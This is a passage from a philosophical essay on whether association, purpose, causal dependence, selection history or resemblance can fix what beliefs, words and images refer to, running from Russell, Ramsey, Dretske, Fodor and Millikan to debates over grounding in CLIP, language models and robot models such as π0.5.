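Russell also argues that believing and merely considering can have different effects only if they differ intrinsically. This is less convincing, because the same spark has different effects in a damp room and in one full of gas. The different effects of believing and considering might likewise come from the rest of the person's state of mind.

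Russell considers another proposal, which he finds in Spinoza and James, that people believe whatever comes to mind unless something opposes it. In Spinoza's example, a boy who imagines a horse, and has nothing else in mind that would rule it out, will take the horse to be there. On this view, doubt is a more sophisticated state than belief. Russell hesitates to reject the proposal because it fits dreams and hallucinations, and because he finds it hard to suppose that a dog could picture a rabbit without taking it to be real. He eventually rejects it because he thinks it can't explain memory, or beliefs such as those of mathematics that lead to no immediate action. He gives these reasons very briefly, and it isn't obvious why an unopposed thought about numbers couldn't count as a belief.

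Russell himself holds that belief requires a feeling, of which there are at least three kinds: memory, expectation and bare assent. He doesn't claim he can analyse them. The feeling has to be directed at the content, not just occur alongside it, since you can remember one thing while only considering another. It can also occur without any content. James reported that nitrous oxide can fill people with conviction while leaving them unable to say what they are convinced of.

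The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* names *The Analysis of Mind* as one of the two initial inspirations for Ramsey's *Facts and Propositions*. Ramsey kept Russell's belief-feelings, though he said readers could substitute another word for "feeling". But he thought that beliefs matter because of their causes and especially their effects. He asked why else anyone should want to have a feeling of belief towards a sentence when it is true. If the effects are what matter, a state with the same effects but no feeling would have a good claim to be a belief.

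### Russell's two machines

On Russell's account, the machine that says "There is a dog" when it smells one has no belief about dogs. Its sentence lacks the associations that would give it meaning, and there is no reason to think the machine has a feeling of assent.

Russell's other machine, a calculator, appears in his discussion of how to tell from the outside whether someone knows something. A boy who says that twice two is four seems to know it, until he also says that twice three is four. Another boy says that twice two is four today and five or six tomorrow. Russell compares the first boy to a weathercock stuck at north-east and the second to one that spins when there is no wind. An accurate instrument changes its response when, and only when, something relevant changes. By this standard, calculating machines are far better than people. If you enter 34,521 times 19,987, the machine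 immediately gives 689,971,227.

Russell nevertheless says that the machine does not *know* the answer, because it has no purpose of its own in giving it, such as impressing someone with its cleverness. He brings in purpose because sensitivity to the facts can't by itself distinguish truth from consistent error. A thermometer that went down in warm weather and up in cold would be just as sensitive as a normal one. Similarly, someone who believed the opposite of the truth about everything would be as sensitive to the facts as someone who was always right, but would "quickly come to a bad end".

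Russell requires purpose for knowledge. He doesn't use it to decide whether the calculator's numerals stand for numbers, and his test for belief is a feeling. If a modern program has no purposes of its own, Russell's reasoning about the calculator would imply that the program knows nothing, but not that its words fail to refer.

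## Whether association can pick out one object

Russell's argument about belief requires an account of meaning that doesn't appeal to belief, and he thought association would provide it. He said a word means an object when past association has given the word the same effects as the object, or nearly the same. People clearly learn words partly by association, but it is less clear that association alone can connect a word with one kind of thing and nothing else.

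### Which effects count

Russell excludes merely mechanical effects, such as broken bones, but this doesn't narrow things down enough. A shout of "Look out!" while you are crossing the road makes you jump aside just as a car would, yet "Look out!" doesn't mean a car. And reading the word "tiger" has almost none of the effects of meeting a tiger, even though the word means the animal.

Russell has a fairly good reply to the first example. People shout "Look out!" about cars, wasps and falling slates, so by his definition the phrase means what these have in common, which is roughly danger. The tiger example is harder to answer. He could say that the effect the word *would* have in suitable circumstances is what matters, such as when a zookeeper bursts in and shouts it. But he would then have to say which circumstances are suitable without assuming that the word means tigers.

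People's associations with a word also differ, but under Russell's definition they can still mean the same thing by it, because the definition compares the word's effects on a person with the object's effects on the *same* person. A postman who has had bad experiences with dogs tenses up at the word "dog", while a breeder smiles. Actual dogs also make the postman tense and the breeder smile, so both mean dogs by the word. They would mean different things if the meaning were the associations themselves.

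Small mismatches also don't matter much on Russell's view, because he thought all meaning is somewhat vague. He compares a word's meaning to a target whose bull's-eye never shrinks to a point, with outer parts that belong to the meaning to a lesser degree. The postman and the breeder may disagree about whether a wolf cross is a dog and still share most of the word's meaning. This reply is weaker for people who have never encountered the thing, since someone who knows "aardvark" only from crosswords has no settled reactions to aardvarks for the word to match.

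### Things that always occur together

When you point at a car and say "motor" to a child, the child also sees wheels and a windscreen and hears an engine. According to Russell, if two things have often occurred close together in time, either can come to cause the other. This principle applies to the engine noise as much as to the car. More experience can separate the car from the noise, since the child will also hear people use the word for parked cars.

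But some things are always seen together. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because anyone who sees one of these sees the others too.

Russell accepts that a word cannot mean one thing rather than another if both things have the same effects on people. This is acceptable for indistinguishable twins, but not for a rabbit and its attached parts. A better reply is that people also count things and say when they have met the same one again. Someone who sees one rabbit will say "one" when asked how many rabbits there are, and "four" when asked how many rabbit legs there are. So "rabbit" and "leg" have different associations with the words "one", "four" and "same".

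Quine doubted that this would settle the matter, because an interpreter could reinterpret the words for counting and sameness too. Even if the reply works, it goes beyond Russell's definition, which is based only on the effects a word shares with its object, not on its links with other words.

### The cow on a dark night

It is a more serious problem that association seems to make error impossible. Suppose Nora is walking home across a field on a dark night. She sees a large shape by the gate and thinks "horse", but it is a cow. She has obviously made a mistake. Russell's definition seems to imply that she hasn't:

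1. Horses have certain effects on Nora. She clicks her tongue, feels in her pocket for sugar and remembers a pony she once had.
2. Through past association, the word "horse" has many of these effects on her.
3. On a dark night, a cow that she takes for a horse has them too.
4. By Russell's rule for general words, a word means the whole kind of thing that has those effects.
5. That kind includes horses, but it also includes cows on dark nights.
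6. So when Nora thinks "horse", the word means *horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night*. There is one by the gate, so she is right.

The same reasoning applies to anything else Nora might mistake for a horse, such as a donkey in fog. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made prominent in the 1980s. A disjunction is an "or" statement, and the theory wrongly gives the word a meaning with an "or" in it. The same problem affects theories on which a word means whatever regularly causes people to use it.

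The disjunction problem is slightly broader than the problem of error, because it arises even when nobody has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of dogs when asked what kind of animal is named "Fido". A causal theory has to explain why that thought means dogs and not dogs-or-questions-about-Fido.

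Counting only what happens in good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance, doesn't solve this problem, because which conditions are good depends on the object. A dark night is good for seeing stars. The good conditions for applying "horse" are presumably those in which people apply it only to horses, and you can't pick those out without already knowing what the word means. Griffin finds a similar circle in attempts to define a word's meaning by its use. People often misuse words, such as when they say "disinterested" but mean "uninterested". If only correct uses determine the meaning, "correct" has to mean correct in meaning. You can't ignore misuse altogether either, because a misuse that becomes common enough changes the meaning, as Griffin says has happened with "fulsome".

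The related distality problem is to explain why a thought is about an object rather than one of the steps between the object and the thought. When Nora sees a horse in daylight, light from the horse forms a pattern on her retinas, which sets off activity in her optic nerves. These steps go with the thought "horse" at least as reliably as the horse does, so reliability alone doesn't explain why the thought is about the animal. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined theories that determine content purely by probabilities, such as how likely a horse is when the thought occurs. Of the eight basic theories and 240 combinations they considered, some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both. This suggests that solving both will require something other than more facts about how often things go together.

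### Russell on purpose, and Wittgenstein's punch

Another of Russell's ideas helps here, though he used it to explain knowledge rather than meaning. The two boys who can't multiply and the two faulty weathercocks fail his test of accuracy because their responses don't track relevant changes. Which changes are relevant depends partly on an instrument's purpose. For a weathercock, wind direction is relevant but wind strength is not. To rule out the reversed thermometer, Russell adds that the response must be appropriate, meaning suited to achieving one's purpose.

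Nora responds the same way to a horse and a cow at night. She has made a mistake if the response is for finding something to ride, since the two animals differ in that respect, but not if it is only for avoiding walking into large animals. Russell adds that only the general type of response has to be appropriate, not every instance. An account of error needs this, because it allows a response that is generally suited to horses to go wrong on a particular night. He ends the lecture by calling purpose "a vital part of theory of knowledge", but he didn't revise his definition of meaning to include it.

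Adding it would not have been enough, because of how Russell defined purpose. He wanted a definition that would apply to animals without assuming anything about what they imagine. A hungry animal is restless and searches until it finds food, then eats and perhaps goes to sleep. He called this a behaviour-cycle, a series of movements that tend to cause a certain result and continue until it occurs. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

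In *Philosophical Remarks*, Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the kind of theory on which what you want is whatever ends your wanting. Suppose you want to eat an apple, and someone punches you in the stomach so that you lose your appetite. On this theory, you wanted the punch, because it ended your wanting.

Russell's exact wording partly protects him from the punch example, since walking towards a fruit bowl doesn't tend to cause punches and he makes an exception for interruptions. But neither defence works against an example in Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, where someone wishes for an apple and a pear satisfies them. Reaching into a fruit bowl may well tend to produce pears, and the pear ends the search without interrupting it.

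In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann explains the objection by distinguishing what fulfils a desire from what satisfies it. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, getting one fulfils her desire but may leave her hungry. A cheese sandwich might satisfy her without fulfilling the desire. Baumann agrees with much of Wittgenstein's criticism, but he thinks satisfaction matters for how people know their own desires. If ham sandwiches keep leaving Annie dissatisfied, she has some reason to doubt that she wants ham.

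Wittgenstein also thought that Russell's theory led to an infinite regress, as Engelmann explains in *Wittgenstein's Critique of Russell's New Theory of Judgment in Philosophical Remarks*. Roughly, if a later feeling of satisfaction determines what you were expecting, something else has to determine that this was the right feeling, and so on. The punch is the more useful objection here because it shows that anything that stops a desire becomes its object, much as anything that sets off a word becomes part of its meaning in the cow example. Purpose can explain error only if something other than the end of the search determines what the purpose is.

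### Ramsey and success

In 1927, Ramsey tied the content of his chicken's belief about caterpillars to the conditions in which its behaviour is useful. Later philosophers developed this idea into a theory called success semantics, which J. T. Whyte defended under that name in 1990. Roughly:

*A belief is true if and only if p, where p is the condition that guarantees that the belief, combined with any desire, will cause an action that fulfils the desire.*

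Suppose Nora believes that the shape is a horse and climbs onto it because she wants to ride home. If it is a horse, she gets her ride, but if it is a cow, she probably doesn't. So "it's a horse or a cow" can't be the belief's truth condition, because it doesn't guarantee that her action succeeds. The belief is therefore false when the shape is a cow, even though cows regularly cause it on dark nights.

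The theory has to cover all the desires that might combine with the belief. If Nora only wanted something warm to lean against, a cow would satisfy that desire just as well, so the desire alone would not rule out the disjunction.

The main difficulty is that "success" means getting what you want, so the theory explains the content of beliefs by the content of desires. If a desire is for whatever ends it, then a punch in the stomach that takes away your appetite counts as what you wanted. If we instead explain desires by beliefs, the explanation is circular.

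It is also hard to see how one fact could *guarantee* success. A real horse won't get Nora home if it is lame. Defenders can reply that she also believes the horse is fit, and that an action succeeds when all the beliefs behind it are true. But many things she has never thought about could still stop her, such as a fallen tree blocking the lane.

### Dretske on indication and learning

Fred Dretske started from natural signs. Smoke indicates fire, and the number of rings in a tree indicates its age. In Dretske's sense, one thing indicates another only if, in the circumstances, the first would not occur without the second. Indication therefore can't be mistaken. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't indicate a fire at all, so it can't indicate one falsely.

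In 1981, Dretske suggested that a word's content is fixed during a learning period. A teacher shows Nora horses in good light and corrects her until she says "horse" only when there is one. Her word now means horses, so if a cow makes her say it years later, she is mistaken. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning a word from using it. He also pointed out that if a cow had come by on a dark night during the lessons, Nora would have said "horse" then too. So even during the lessons, her word indicated only that there was either a horse or a cow at night.

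Dretske gave a different account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a state in Nora's brain indicates horses in the conditions in which she learns about them. When she holds out sugar to a horse, she gets to stroke it, and this reward strengthens the link between the brain state and holding out sugar. The state comes to control her behaviour *because* it indicated horses, and so it acquires the function of indicating them. It can then fail to perform that function, just as a fuel gauge can give a false reading. When a cow triggers the state, the state misrepresents the cow as a horse.

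Russell describes a case of learning that fits this account quite well. Hunters attract stags by imitating the calls of other deer, and the older a stag is, the better the imitation has to be. Presumably experience has changed which sounds attract the older stag, because some came from deer and others from men, though a good enough imitation can still fool it.

The brain state indicated several things while Nora was learning. Whenever there was a horse, there was also something horse-shaped, and the reward came when both were present. If the state's function is to indicate horse-shaped things, it is not in error when a convincing model of a horse triggers it. Dretske needs a reason to say that the state came to control her behavior because it indicated horses rather than horse-shaped things.

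### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed a solution that doesn't rely on purposes or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he first published it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. Horses cause Nora to think "horse", and so do cows on dark nights. Fodor asks what would happen if we broke each connection.

Cows on dark nights make Nora think "horse" only because she takes them for horses. If horses stopped making her think "horse", the cows would stop too. But if she started carrying a torch and no longer mistook cows for horses, horses would still make her think "horse". The cow connection depends on the horse connection but not the other way round, which Fodor calls asymmetric dependence. The word means horses because the other connections depend on the horse connection.

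This also deals with the question about Fido, since Fido makes people think "dog" only because dogs do. Unlike the appeal to good conditions, it doesn't need a list of the conditions in which people make no mistakes.

The natural explanation for why the cow connection depends on the horse connection is that Nora's word already means horse, and she applies it to the cow because the cow looks like a horse. If that is the only explanation, asymmetric dependence is a result of meaning and can't be what meaning consists in. Fodor could reply that he is giving only a sufficient condition for meaning, and that any mechanism may produce this dependence. That reply is fair if some mechanism can produce it without itself depending on meaning, but he still needs to give an example.

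The distality problem also returns. Horses affect Nora only through how they look, sound and smell. If the look of a horse no longer made her think "horse", it seems horses wouldn't either, so her word would mean the look rather than the animal. Fodor replied that no single appearance is essential, since people can recognise a horse by its whinny or its hoofprints. This reply is plausible for people, but less so for the many animals that respond to one narrow kind of stimulus.

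### Millikan and the frog

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but if an experimenter throws small pellets past the frog, it snaps at those too. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap in both cases. If that state represents flies, the frog has misrepresented the pellet, but if it represents small dark moving things, the frog has represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

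Ruth Millikan's theory is a kind of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state represents what selection or learning gave it the function of indicating. David Papineau proposed another version in 1984. Millikan (1989) looks at how the rest of the frog *uses* the state:

1. The function of a mechanism is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so pumping is the heart's function.
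2. One mechanism in the frog produces the signal, and others use it to shoot out the tongue, swallow and digest.
3. These other mechanisms helped the frog's ancestors to survive by getting food into their stomachs, which worked only when there was food at the place where the tongue struck.
4. So the signal represents that there is food there.
5. When a pellet sets it off, the signal is false.

The signal doesn't have to be right most of the time. In another of Millikan's examples, beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, which then dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they still mean danger, because the times when there was danger explain why beavers kept slapping. On a theory where signs mean whatever usually causes them, those slaps wouldn't mean danger.

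Russell came close to this point in his lecture on instinct. He quotes a report of ants that look after a beetle's larvae as carefully as their own young, though the larvae eat the ants' young. He concludes that instinct serves a biological end the animal doesn't have to foresee, and achieves it only in the animal's usual circumstances. His conclusion could also apply to the frog and the pellets.

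Teleosemantics can also help success semantics with desires, by explaining why hunger is a desire for food even if a punch would end it. Hunger has the function of getting you to eat, because that is how it helped your ancestors survive. It is harder to explain how you can want an apple and not a pear, since natural selection presumably didn't favour that preference. Learning might explain it, but then Dretske's difficulty returns.

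Fodor objected that we can't tell from natural selection exactly what the frog represents. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so a frog that caught small dark moving things generally caught flies and food as well. Supporters of teleosemantics also disagree with one another about what the frog represents. Karen Neander argued that it represents what its visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. On that view, the frog doesn't misrepresent the pellet.

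This is a problem for a theory meant to explain misrepresentation, but it may not refute the theory. On either view, the frog would be wrong if an electrode triggered the signal when nothing was there. And perhaps nothing in a frog is precise enough to match the English word "fly" rather than "food".

### Swampman

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has never met these people or learned a word, and it has no ancestors.

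According to Davidson, Swampman couldn't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it hadn't learned the word in a way that would give it that meaning. Teleosemantics seems to imply that Swampman's thoughts are not about anything when it first steps out of the swamp, because no selection or learning has given its states any functions. Many people find this hard to believe. If Swampman says it wants coffee, walks to the kitchen and makes some, it seems to have been thinking about coffee.

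Millikan accepts the conclusion. Papineau argues that teleosemantics describes what representation actually is, just as chemistry describes what water actually is, so an imaginary creature is not a counterexample. Supporters can also point out that, by the same reasoning, Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, though it pumps well. And Swampman would start to learn straight away, so its states might soon acquire functions.

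Asymmetric dependence doesn't obviously require a history. Swampman would respond to horses and cows just as Davidson would have, so its word "horse" could mean horses from the start. This seems plausible for kinds, but less so for individuals. If Davidson's friend has a twin Davidson never met, only Davidson's past explains why his thoughts are about the friend rather than the twin, and Swampman lacks that past.

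Russell's definition makes meaning depend on history. It requires *past* association, so Swampman's words would at first mean nothing, however closely their effects matched those of horses or houses.

### What is left of Russell's view

Association alone is not enough for meaning, since it can't explain why Nora is wrong about the cow. If a cow at night can have the same effects as a horse, shared effects can't be what connects her word with horses. Dretske's account still keeps much of what Russell wanted, since past experience gives a sign its meaning. It adds that the sign came to control behaviour because of its connection with a particular kind of thing.

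If Millikan is right, the premise that signs have meaning *only* through associations is also too strong. A frog may snap correctly at the first fly it sees, before it has associated anything with flies. In that case, the signal that triggers the snap gets its meaning from what happened to the frog's ancestors.

The derivative-reference thesis doesn't depend on association, because a belief could still get its reference from the meanings of its parts if those parts got their meanings from learned or inherited functions, or from asymmetric dependence. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all try to explain meaning without assuming that anyone already has beliefs, so if any of them succeeds, Russell's argument is not circular. Ramsey's approach can help Russell only with a separate explanation of what people want.

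## Whether images refer by resembling things

Words don't look like what they mean, so something else has to connect them with their objects. A picture of a horse looks like a horse and not much like a cow, which might explain why it is of a horse without any appeal to habit, learning or natural selection. Russell thought an image's meaning depended on association as well as likeness, but he also thought likeness gave some images a very simple kind of truth.

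### Russell's room

Russell calls a mental picture that can be true or false an image-proposition. In his example, someone remembers a room and pictures the window to the left of the door. The image is true if the window really is to the left of the door.

Few beliefs fit this pattern. Negative beliefs don't, since images have no equivalent of "not". Russell's example "Caesar was 2,000 years before Foch" doesn't either (Ferdinand Foch commanded the Allied armies in 1918). You can picture both men, but you can't put 2,000 years between the two pictures. Russell admits that this example may be unfair, because "2,000 years before" is not a direct relation, so he also considers the belief that the sun is brighter than the moon. Your image of sunlight may happen to be brighter than your image of moonlight, but you could hold the belief with two equally dim images, and having a bright image and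 a dim one is not the same as comparing them.

Even an image of a room doesn't refer to that room by likeness alone, since many rooms have a window to the left of the door. Russell's rule compares the real window and door with "the images which mean them", so it applies only once the images already mean a particular window and door. Suppose you misremember your grandmother's kitchen, and your image looks exactly like a hotel room in Leeds. You are picturing the kitchen inaccurately, but if likeness decided which room the image was of, you would be picturing the hotel room accurately.

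### Why likeness is not enough

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw anyone. Most people would say it hasn't drawn Churchill. But if a cartoonist drew an identical line, it could well be a drawing of Churchill, so the likeness can't be what makes the line a drawing of him.

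Putnam thought the same was true of words and mental images. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives his general condition that a word can't refer to a thing without the right kind of causal link to it. Anyone who knows Churchill's face will recognise it in the ant's line, so one could reply that the line does depict him. But that connection with Churchill comes from the onlooker, since someone who had only ever met Churchill's double would see the double in it.

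The American philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the resemblance theory in *Languages of Art* (1968). One of his objections, as *Theories of Pictorial Representation* explains, is that resemblance is symmetrical and representation isn't. If a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Many things also resemble each other without representing each other. Cars from the same production line look almost exactly alike, but none of them is a picture of the others. A painting of a castle is flat and covered in paint, so in most ways it is more like other paintings than like a castle.

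Supporters of resemblance can easily answer the objection about symmetry by saying that a picture represents what it resembles only if someone made it so that people would notice the resemblance. The portrait meets this condition but the Duke does not, so he doesn't represent the portrait even though he resembles it. But the maker's purpose then explains much of what likeness was supposed to explain.

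Images might instead refer through a more abstract likeness. A tram map doesn't look much like south London, but its stops are in the same order as those on the ground. However, the order of ten stops on a map also matches the order of ten people in a queue, or of ten kings by date of death. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that such matches are trivially easy to find. They think a matching structure can contribute to reference, but only if causes and history also connect the representation with the thing.

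Resemblance can also leave unclear what is happening in a picture. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. It would look the same if he were sliding downhill in that position. A film would show which way he was moving, but it wouldn't help with Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a boxer in a certain stance. Someone could use that picture to show how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man stood in a particular fight. This is closely related to Russell's problem with "not". A no-smoking sign expresses "not" with a line through the cigarette, but people have to learn what the line means.

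### What likeness can do

Resemblance may still matter once something else has settled what a picture is of. Kortbein, in *Nelson Goodman, "Reality Remade" (from Languages of Art)*, describes a fallback view that Goodman considers, in which a picture that already stands for something represents that thing to the extent that it resembles it. Suppose a portrait is of Wellington because he sat for it. The long nose in the painting then represents him as having a long nose. If the painter had given him a snub nose, it would still be a portrait of Wellington, but an inaccurate one. Similarly, your image of your grandmother's kitchen is of that kitchen because it comes from your time there, even though it gets the window wrong.

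Even this modest view needs something besides likeness, because a picture resembles its object only in some respects. A black-and-white photograph doesn't represent the people in it as grey. Viewers know that the shapes and shades count and the missing colours don't. This doesn't refute the view, since people can learn how to read a kind of picture much as they learn what a red line on a map means. But likeness alone can't determine even how a picture represents its object.

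When objects are in plain sight, attention may determine which one a person's perception refers to. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, argue that the visual system picks out objects before it represents what they are like. They cite experiments in which people watch identical shapes move around a screen. The experimenter briefly marks some of the shapes, and people can then keep track of those. Because the shapes all look the same, people must be relying on where each one is and how it has moved.

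Raftopoulos and Müller describe the result as a kind of file that the visual system opens for each object and can later add features to, such as colour. If they are right, you can be looking at a particular house before you have classified it as a house. This would give the defence of resemblance the link it needs between perception and the object, one that doesn't rely on likeness. It doesn't directly explain how you can think about St Paul's when you can't see it. They call their account only a first step, and suggest that later uses of a concept depend on a causal chain that goes back to a perceptual encounter of this kind.

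### Models trained on captioned pictures

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness at each point. A neural network called an image encoder turns the grid into a vector. The vector for a photograph of a tram doesn't look like a tram, so it can resemble one only abstractly, through its relations to the vectors for other pictures.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, shows how developers can connect such vectors with words. They trained it on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. Suppose a training batch contains just three pictures, of a tram, a horse and a kettle, each with its caption:

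1. The image encoder produces a vector for each picture, and a text encoder produces one for each caption.
2. The program compares every picture with every caption, which gives nine similarity scores.
3. Training adjusts both encoders so that the three correct pairs score higher and the six incorrect pairs score lower.

Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture i and caption j. The model's probability that caption j belongs to picture i is

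P(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a number that controls how sharply the model favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the correct caption for each picture, and of the correct picture for each caption. Afterwards, CLIP can sort pictures it has never processed before by finding the closest of several captions, such as "a photo of a tram" and "a photo of a horse".

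Many chatbots that accept pictures are instead built on an existing language model, in some cases with its parameters left unchanged. Developers train a component that converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on many pictures of trams is not enough to make CLIP's word "tram" refer to trams. CLIP has what they call sensorimotor grounding, a link between words and sensory or motor states within the same system. But they think it lacks referential grounding, a link between its states and things in the world, because its training rewards it only for matching pictures with captions. In 2023 they concluded that CLIP fails to achieve referential grounding, but in a later revision they call it doubtful that CLIP achieves it.

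A well-known mistake by CLIP illustrates their worry. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. This is an error if CLIP's job is to say what is in front of the camera, but if its job is only to guess what caption a picture would have online, "iPod" isn't such a bad guess, because pictures containing that word often have captions about iPods. CLIP's training doesn't clearly determine which job it has.

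### The sensorigraph

Perhaps CLIP's data is too limited, and a model trained on a lifetime of sights, sounds and movements would do better. Coelho Mollo and Millière address this with a thought experiment. In the distant future, scientists give millions of people a brain implant at birth, called a sensorigraph, that perfectly records everything they perceive and every movement they make, including speech and writing. Engineers use the recordings to train a network called the S-model, which divides them into clips of perhaps five seconds and learns to predict each clip from the ones before. Given a recording of the start of someone's morning, it could generate a continuation that nobody could tell from a real recording.

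The S-model would link the word "tram" to the hum of the rails, the look of the carriages and the movement of stepping aboard. But it has never encountered a tram. Like a text-only model, it learns from other people's encounters by predicting what comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that links between words and sensory states, however rich, don't guarantee reference. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

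This shows that sensory data alone isn't sufficient for reference, but not that the S-model would fail to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model trained only on the moves of a board game may come to represent the board, because tracking the board helps it predict the next move. Tracking trams would likewise help the S-model predict the next clip at a tram stop. If the board-game model's states can represent a board, it is hard to see why the S-model's couldn't represent trams. Sensory data might then make reference much easier to achieve, even if reference doesn't consist in having such data.

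They also deny that reference requires sensory data. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that language models can meet the paper's conditions for reference "even without multimodality or embodiment", that is, without other kinds of input or a body. The sensorigraph doesn't establish this claim, which depends on whether training on text can give a model's states the right links to the world and the right functions.

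A robot body doesn't guarantee reference either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. But the developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so it is unclear why the robot's movements would affect what the model's words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a 2020 experiment in a virtual room. A program controlled a simulated body that looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved the objects, told the program to pick up a dax, and rewarded it for choosing the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this program's states refer to the virtual objects.

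### Harnad's case for the senses

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, thinks this underrates the senses. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he replies that a word such as "apple" is directly grounded for you if you can recognise the things it refers to and do things with them. You can learn most other words from descriptions, but those descriptions have to include some words you learned another way. He estimates from work on the structure of dictionaries that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest.

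People blind from birth know a lot about colours. Harnad argues that they understand what they are told because they have touched, heard and handled plenty of other things, so their knowledge doesn't show that someone can learn what words refer to just by being told. A text-only model has no such experience to start from. He thinks a language model that was also an independent robot, able to learn to recognise and handle things, "would have a shot at it", provided its abilities came close to a person's across a whole life.

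Many psychologists make a similar point about people. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, hold that words can't get their meaning only from associations with one another, and that perception and action link them to experience. This makes it likely that human language depends on the senses, but it leaves open whether a machine's words could get their meaning some other way.

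Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking the word "apple" to a sensory state only links one representation to another, and we still have to explain how the sensory state is about apples. Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them on this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, but argues that their own solution doesn't work. The objection is a good one against the idea that a mental picture of an apple is about apples because it looks like one, but it is weaker against Harnad's reply, because recognising and picking up an apple involves the apple itself.

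Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Harnad asks what would make words mean something *to* the model, and he links this with understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the model's states and outputs refer to things, and they say explicitly that reference wouldn't show that the model understands anything. A text-only model could therefore meet their standard without meeting Harnad's.

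### Experiments with pictures and robots

Experiments can at least test whether pictures change what a model has learned about the things its words stand for. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features…* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared several language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings. In one set, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each sense and how much they use body parts such as the hands or mouth to interact with it.

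The models agreed with people most on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less on sensory qualities, and least on bodily action. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual ratings, which suggests that pictures add something that text leaves out, though the models probably differed in size and other training too. The result is weaker evidence about reference, because a person who has never smelled a durian may misjudge how much smell matters to it and still be talking about durians.

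Robots provide a more direct test, because you can see whether a robot picks up the object you name. In a 2026 Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call newer "vision-language-action" models the most interesting cases of this kind. Developers train these models on pictures, language and robot movements together, so some internal states may persist because they help the robot act successfully.

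One of these models is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence described in 2025. Its developers had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and captioned pictures from the web. They tested the model by asking it to move particular objects in homes that were not in the training data. It did worse when they trained it without the web data, especially with kinds of objects that the robot recordings didn't include. So captioned pictures can help a model's words guide a robot to the right object, even when no robot in the training data has handled that kind of object.

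A critic could say that π0.5 mostly learned another kind of prediction, like the S-model's, because it was trained mainly to imitate recorded movements. That criticism applies less to a later model in the series, π\*0.6, which also learned from its own successes and failures at tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. This more than doubled how much it got done on some of the hardest tasks. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, it is a better candidate for reference because it learned partly from results, such as whether there was coffee in the cup, and not only from how well it copied a recording. But the tests measured how well it did the tasks, not whether practice had changed what its words referred to.

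## Borrowed meaning and the symbol grounding problem

The word "coffee" on a shopping list stands for coffee, but only because somebody wrote it there to remember what to buy. Philosophers call this derived meaning, because a thing has it only when some mind uses or interprets it. Original meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. John Haugeland and other philosophers used this distinction to separate minds from machines. As Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), an automatic door doesn't literally know anything, and people naturally say it "knows" when to open because they extend their own intentionality to their tools.

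Russell's claim that a belief's reference derives from the meanings of its parts differs from Searle and Haugeland's account of how marks get their meaning from minds. A knot in a handkerchief may have the derived meaning "phone your sister" without having any meaningful parts. If Russell is right, the Londoner's belief that a tram is coming gets its reference from its parts, but nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about a tram. So showing that meaning is derivative in one sense doesn't show that it is derivative in the other.

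### Whether anything has original meaning

The usual argument for original meaning is that borrowing has to end somewhere:

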